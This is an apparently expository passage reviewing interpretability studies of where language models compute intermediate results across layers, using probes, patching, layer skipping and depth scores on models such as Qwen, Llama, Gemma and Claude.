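By this standard, all nine models worked out both values of a two-step problem only after they had started to write. In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy for each value first passed 90% at the token just before the model wrote it. Before the model started writing, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time. Five of the nine models had the same figure, 17.8%, which suggests that their probes guessed the most common digit.

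The best early probe for B reached 50.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% in the 32-billion-parameter version. This could mean that the models had partly worked out B, but the probe may also have done some of the addition. If the activation contains the two numbers $a$ and $b$ in linear form, a linear probe can give each digit $s$ the score

$$s\,(a + b) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

which is highest when $s$ equals $a + b$. For 4 + 1, the digits 4, 5 and 6 get scores of 12, 12.5 and 12. The problems also include subtraction, so this formula alone wouldn't be right every time. An input-only baseline would help show how much of the early signal comes from the model.

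Kudo and colleagues then used patching to find where the written answers come from. They divided the activations of Qwen2.5-7B into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, and replaced one block at a time with activations from a different problem. Replacing activations at the equation for B in the original problem had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B, but replacing them at the same equation in the written steps affected it. In some other model families, the original problem also had a weak influence.

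When the model then inserted 5 into "A = 3 + 5", it depended strongly on the step "B = 5" and not on the calculation before that step. It appears to reuse the sub-answer it has written instead of calculating it again. The team concludes that, at least on these problems, the written steps are faithful, meaning that the final answer depends on them. The experiments don't test whether the model had already planned the steps before writing them.

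Some problems also contained an equation for a variable that the model didn't need. No probe could reliably read this variable's value at any point, and Kudo and colleagues suggest that the models avoid unnecessary calculations. The early readings make this less clear, because before Qwen2.5-32B began writing, the best probes were right 64.4% of the time for the unneeded variable and 62.8% for the sub-answer B. Any early calculation therefore seems to treat both variables alike, and only the needed value becomes fully readable later.

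The timing also depends on how much the model expects to write. The team gave Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of two-step problem with different instructions by example:

| What the model writes | Correct answers | Best early probe for B | Best early probe for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Only the values of B and A | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Only the value of A | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

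When the model writes less, both values are easier to decode before the output begins. The model may compute more while reading if the examples show that it will have to answer quickly. Kudo and colleagues stress that no probe reached 90% when the model wrote only A. But the model was right only 77.8% of the time, so a probe that accurately decoded its result would also have fallen short. Once the output had begun, the best probes reached 79.2% for B and 80.7% for A, close to the model's own accuracy. These figures are compatible with a model that computes both values internally on most problems and fails on the rest.

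## What early, middle and late layers contribute

The traces so far each come from a small set of prompts. In Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate result 21 affects the answer at about 71% of the network's depth, and in Gemma-2-9B the heads that solve a logic problem lie in layers 19 to 30. We can't tell from these results whether the same layers do similar work on other prompts. To find out, researchers take the same measurement at every layer and combine the results from many inputs.

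### Three measures that can disagree

Layer $\ell$ adds the vector $c_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ to the residual stream. Its direct effect on an answer $w$ is the part of the answer's logit that comes straight from this vector:

$$\text{direct effect} = u_w \cdot c_\ell$$

Here $u_w$ is the answer's row in the unembedding matrix, and the divisor in the final rescaling step keeps its normal value. The direct effects of all layers and the embedding add up to the logit, but this measure leaves out any effect $c_\ell$ has through later layers.

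Skipping a layer also captures its indirect effects. To skip layer $s$, the researcher passes the residual stream from layer $s-1$ straight to layer $s+1$, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the answer's logit or the model's accuracy falls.

A researcher can also measure how much skipping layer $s$ changes what a later layer computes. If layer $\ell$ adds $\bar{c}_\ell$ instead of $c_\ell$ in the run without layer $s$, the relative change is

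$$D(s, \ell) = \frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar{c}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert}$$

Suppose that, in the poker example, layer 10 writes "full house" in a direction that the unembedding ignores. Layer 20 reads it and adds 2 to A's lead. Layer 22 also reads it and normally adds 1, which brings the lead to 3, but it adds 2.5 if layer 20 has added nothing.

| Layer | Direct effect on A's lead | Loss of lead when skipped | Largest change in a later layer |
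|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 150% |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Layer 10 has no direct effect, but A has no lead without it. Layer 20 adds the most to the lead, but skipping it reduces the lead only slightly because layer 22 compensates. This compensation also explains the 150% in the last column. So a large effect on a later layer doesn't prove that the later layer builds on the earlier one's result.

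### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark skipped layers of several GPT-2 and Pythia models one at a time, and separately swapped neighbouring layers so that, for example, layer 11 ran before layer 10. The models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting text, except when the change involved the first layer or, in the Pythia models, the last. Belrose and colleagues had already reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that skipping any single layer except the first barely affected predictions.

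Swapping neighbouring layers did less damage than skipping layers, so neighbouring layers can do some of their work in either order. Multi-step inference in which each step needs the previous result should be more sensitive to layer order, but ordinary text rarely requires it.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
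|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join tokens into words and names | early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | add information about words and entities | probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | turn this information into candidates for the next token | neurons that promote particular tokens become common around the midpoint |
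| Residual sharpening | remove features and candidates that are no longer useful | neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The neuron counts in the last two rows are based on direct effects. Lad and colleagues compared the vector that each MLP neuron writes with the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. Neurons that promote tokens are most common at about 85% of the network's depth, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them in the last few layers.

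Several neurons often promote the same prediction, which may be why removing one late layer does little harm. For example, a probe that read a group of neurons was better at predicting whether the next token would be "ing" than a probe that read only one.

Lad and colleagues stress that the stages overlap and that the model may process some kinds of tokens differently. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and they averaged their results across a million tokens of mostly ordinary text. A layer that matters only for two-hop questions would look dispensable in such an average.

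*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) describes how removing layers affects performance on a range of tasks. Early layers mattered most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating answers. The pattern varied with the model and with how performance was measured.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applies the tuned lens to multiple-choice questions and reports that the first half of the network promotes the letters of the valid options, and later layers choose between them. The paper also concludes that early layers predict common words and later layers correct these predictions. The lens may contribute to that result, since its fixed offset would also favour common words.

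### Combining information in the middle layers

Lad's second stage is broad. To identify a full house, for instance, a model has to gather information about the cards and then combine it. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that combine the information.

Researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output while Qwen3-8B wrote answers to ten maths word problems. For every pair of heads, they estimated how well the current sizes predict the next ones. They separated shared information, which either head provides by itself, from joint information, which only the two together provide. Whether two cards form a pair is joint information, since neither card reveals it alone. Heads in the early and late layers mostly preserved shared information, while heads in the middle layers scored higher on joint information.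 But the size of an output doesn't reveal what it contains, so this is indirect evidence that the middle-layer heads combine facts.

A test with word patterns is easier to interpret. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share the pattern ABBA but use different words. The researchers trained probes to recognise such patterns in one set of words and tested them on another. The probes did best on what the middle layers add to the stream, where individual words were also harder to identify. So the middle layers seem to represent the pattern separately from the words, just as a general representation of "full house" would be separate from kings and fours.

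In Gemma 3 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for joint information hurt accuracy on maths problems more than removing random heads, and removing the heads that mostly preserve information hurt it least. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found similar patterns in five models from three families, but they tested only mathematical and symbolic tasks and did not identify the algorithm the heads carry out.

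### Where the J-lens becomes readable

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three ranges of layers. J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third. From about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, they contain abstract concepts, including intermediate conclusions. In the final layers, they contain the next token instead.

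Several measurements change at about the same depths. The readout's top concept tends to persist across neighbouring tokens in the middle layers, but changes from one token to the next in earlier and later layers. The J-lens almost never predicts the model's next token in the early layers. Its accuracy rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps near the end.

These measurements all depend on the J-lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries:

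$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At each layer, they measured the resulting activation's position on the line from the activation for pure B (0) to the one for pure A (1). In the early layers, the position rises roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stays close to 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them as $\alpha$ changes, as if the activation represented one country rather than a blend.

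This suggests that something in the network changes near the boundary, but not that the earlier layers lack usable concepts. Patchscopes found bridge entities at around layer 9 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, and the R-lens produced sensible readings even earlier in other models. Gurnee and colleagues add that the boundary is more gradual in some models, and that studying only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the boundary look sharper than it is.

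### Removing the strongest J-lens directions

In the two-hop experiments, removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position could bring accuracy close to zero. The team tried the same ablation on a wider range of tasks, in light, medium and heavy versions that covered different ranges of layers. The heavy version had very different effects on different tasks:

| Scores near normal | Scores well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
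|---|---|
| multiple-choice knowledge questions | two-hop questions |
| finding an answer in a given passage | trivia questions without options |
| classifying sentiment | completing analogies |
| judging whether a sentence is acceptable | translation and summaries |
| finding the odd one out | decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

On ordinary text, the ablation usually changed the model's predictions much less than on two-hop questions. The predictions it did change often relied on an unstated inference, such as one about the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

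Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but that the model can do much routine processing without it. However, the tasks also differ in how the model answers. On the left, it mostly chooses an option, assigns a label or copies from a passage, while on the right it has to generate the answer. The J-space might therefore be needed for generating content, even when little reasoning is involved. Asking the same two-hop questions with and without answer options would help separate these explanations.

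Results on maths word problems support the team's account. The ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The model has to generate an answer in both cases, but it can use written steps in place of intermediate results held in the J-space.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model works through a problem step by step within one forward pass, it should use its later layers more on problems with more steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this prediction on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models.

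In tests of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems, the layers' contributions became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The two measures therefore give different results, as they did in the poker example.

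Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half again had very little influence. The logit lens predictions also move towards the model's final prediction from about the middle layer. They conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, and that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token.

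To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated a depth score. If $e_\ell$ is the average effect of layer $\ell$ on later layers at later tokens, the score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The score is the same kind of average as the centre of mass in Litman's chess study. The team used 20 random problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score did not increase with difficulty or number of hops.

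Csordás and colleagues also tested through how many layers the model needs the information at each token. They replaced a token's activation after a given layer with an average activation and recorded how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. Numbers needed for later steps did not matter in later layers than the others did, so the researchers saw no sign that the model was using the result of one step in the next. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

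They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model mostly spreads similar computations over more layers, although they tested only one pair of models.

Depth seems to help. Across 132 open models, deeper ones performed better even after accounting for width. It remains unclear how the models solve harder problems if they don't use their layers differently.

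### Whether the results conflict

Claude Opus 4.5 appears to compute 21 and then use it to produce 42 in the last third of its layers. This seems to contradict the finding that layers in the second half barely build on one another. However, the two studies used different models, which may actually differ in this respect. Nanda and his collaborators also failed to reproduce the arithmetic findings on Qwen 3.6 27B.

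The tasks differ as well. Anthropic's prompt requires an immediate answer, so the model has to keep its intermediate results in its activations. Models usually write out their steps for maths word problems, so each forward pass has to compute less. If the MATH answers in the depth-score test contained worked solutions, a harder problem may have needed more written text without needing a longer chain of inference steps within any one forward pass.

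This explanation doesn't work for MQuAKE, whose answers are short. But the MQuAKE questions were a random sample, and models often fail to connect the hops even when they know every fact. Including questions that a model can't solve in the average could hide a longer chain on the questions it can solve.

The depth score would also miss the chain in Opus for the simpler reason that it counts only effects on later tokens, while 21, 42 and 49 all appear at the last token of the prompt. The replacement experiment doesn't rule out such a chain either. If a model has moved all the numbers to the last token by the middle of the network, replacing them at their original positions has no effect, even if the calculation is still going on.

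The score can even miss a longer chain that does affect later tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model each have an effect of 1 and the others have none. The depth score is 20.5. If an extra hop doubles the effects of layers 20 and 21, the model is doing more work, but

$$d = \frac{820 + 20 + 21}{42} = 20.5$$

If the extra hop instead gives layers 45 and 46 an effect of 1, the score rises only to 21.7. With 20 examples per level, noise could easily hide a change this small.

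The measure that includes the current token is harder to reconcile with the trace in Opus. Csordás and colleagues took its maximum over all tokens and problems, so even a rare dependence between two late layers should have shown up. Their findings are good evidence that Llama doesn't normally build on intermediate results in its second half, at least on maths word problems. They don't rule out that a model can do so when a prompt requires several unwritten steps. Measuring Llama the same way on short arithmetic prompts that it answers correctly would give a fairer comparison with Opus.

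### Later tests of depth

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) supports the finding that difficulty has little effect. The share of layers that a model effectively uses stayed about the same for easy and hard tasks, and training on long chains of thought did not increase it. The share was also roughly constant across model sizes, so a deeper model can still do more work in sequence. If the share were 60%, for example, a 32-layer model would use about 19 layers and an 80-layer model would use 48.

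*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a task in which models combine chains of relations. As the chains grew longer, the models used more layers to bring together information from different tokens.

After fine-tuning that preserved their general language ability, the models used more of their early layers to combine information, but did not reach plausible answers sooner on easier problems. After fine-tuning with fewer constraints, they used more layers overall and did reach plausible answers sooner on easier problems. If a model starts combining information earlier, its average depth can fall even though it uses more layers, which is another reason not to rely on an average alone.

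Csordás and colleagues also found that when they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, especially in a design that shares weights between layers. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of data made little difference. They based these conclusions on a few examples that they inspected by hand.

### Where models collect information and pass it on

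Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of attention heads in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 whose weights are especially good at copying J-lens vectors from one token to another. Most are in the first half of those layers. After the team removed these heads, 67% of the 25 strongest concepts in the J-lens readout remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads therefore have a large effect on the concepts in the readout but a small direct role in ordinary next-token prediction.

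This transfer may work differently in other models. In most of the models that Csordás and colleagues studied, early layers at one token already influence the computation at later tokens. In Qwen 3 32B, this influence begins only around layer 40, where a single layer moves most of the information from earlier tokens. A researcher who examined only the last token, in layers before that one, might miss intermediate conclusions that the model had already computed at earlier tokens.

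In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) examined whether models collect information at punctuation marks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set to zero either the activations at full stops and question marks or all the other activations. The punctuation activations at a layer are necessary if the model fails without them and sufficient if it succeeds with them alone.

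Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 first gathers information at the full stops, then moves it to the question mark around layer 7.

Zeroing activations can also be misleading. At layer 4, GPT-2 answers well when the researchers zero every activation except the question mark's, but poorly when they zero only those of the full stops. The question mark is intact in both cases, so the model still has the information it needs. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute this information. The full stops may therefore seem necessary at this layer even though the model doesn't need the information they contain.

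The differences between the three models could come partly from fine-tuning, which updated all of GPT-2's weights but used a method that makes smaller changes for DeepSeek and Gemma. In tests that replaced one layer's activations with another's, the middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were hard to replace, while DeepSeek's layers were more interchangeable on prompts that contain logical rules.
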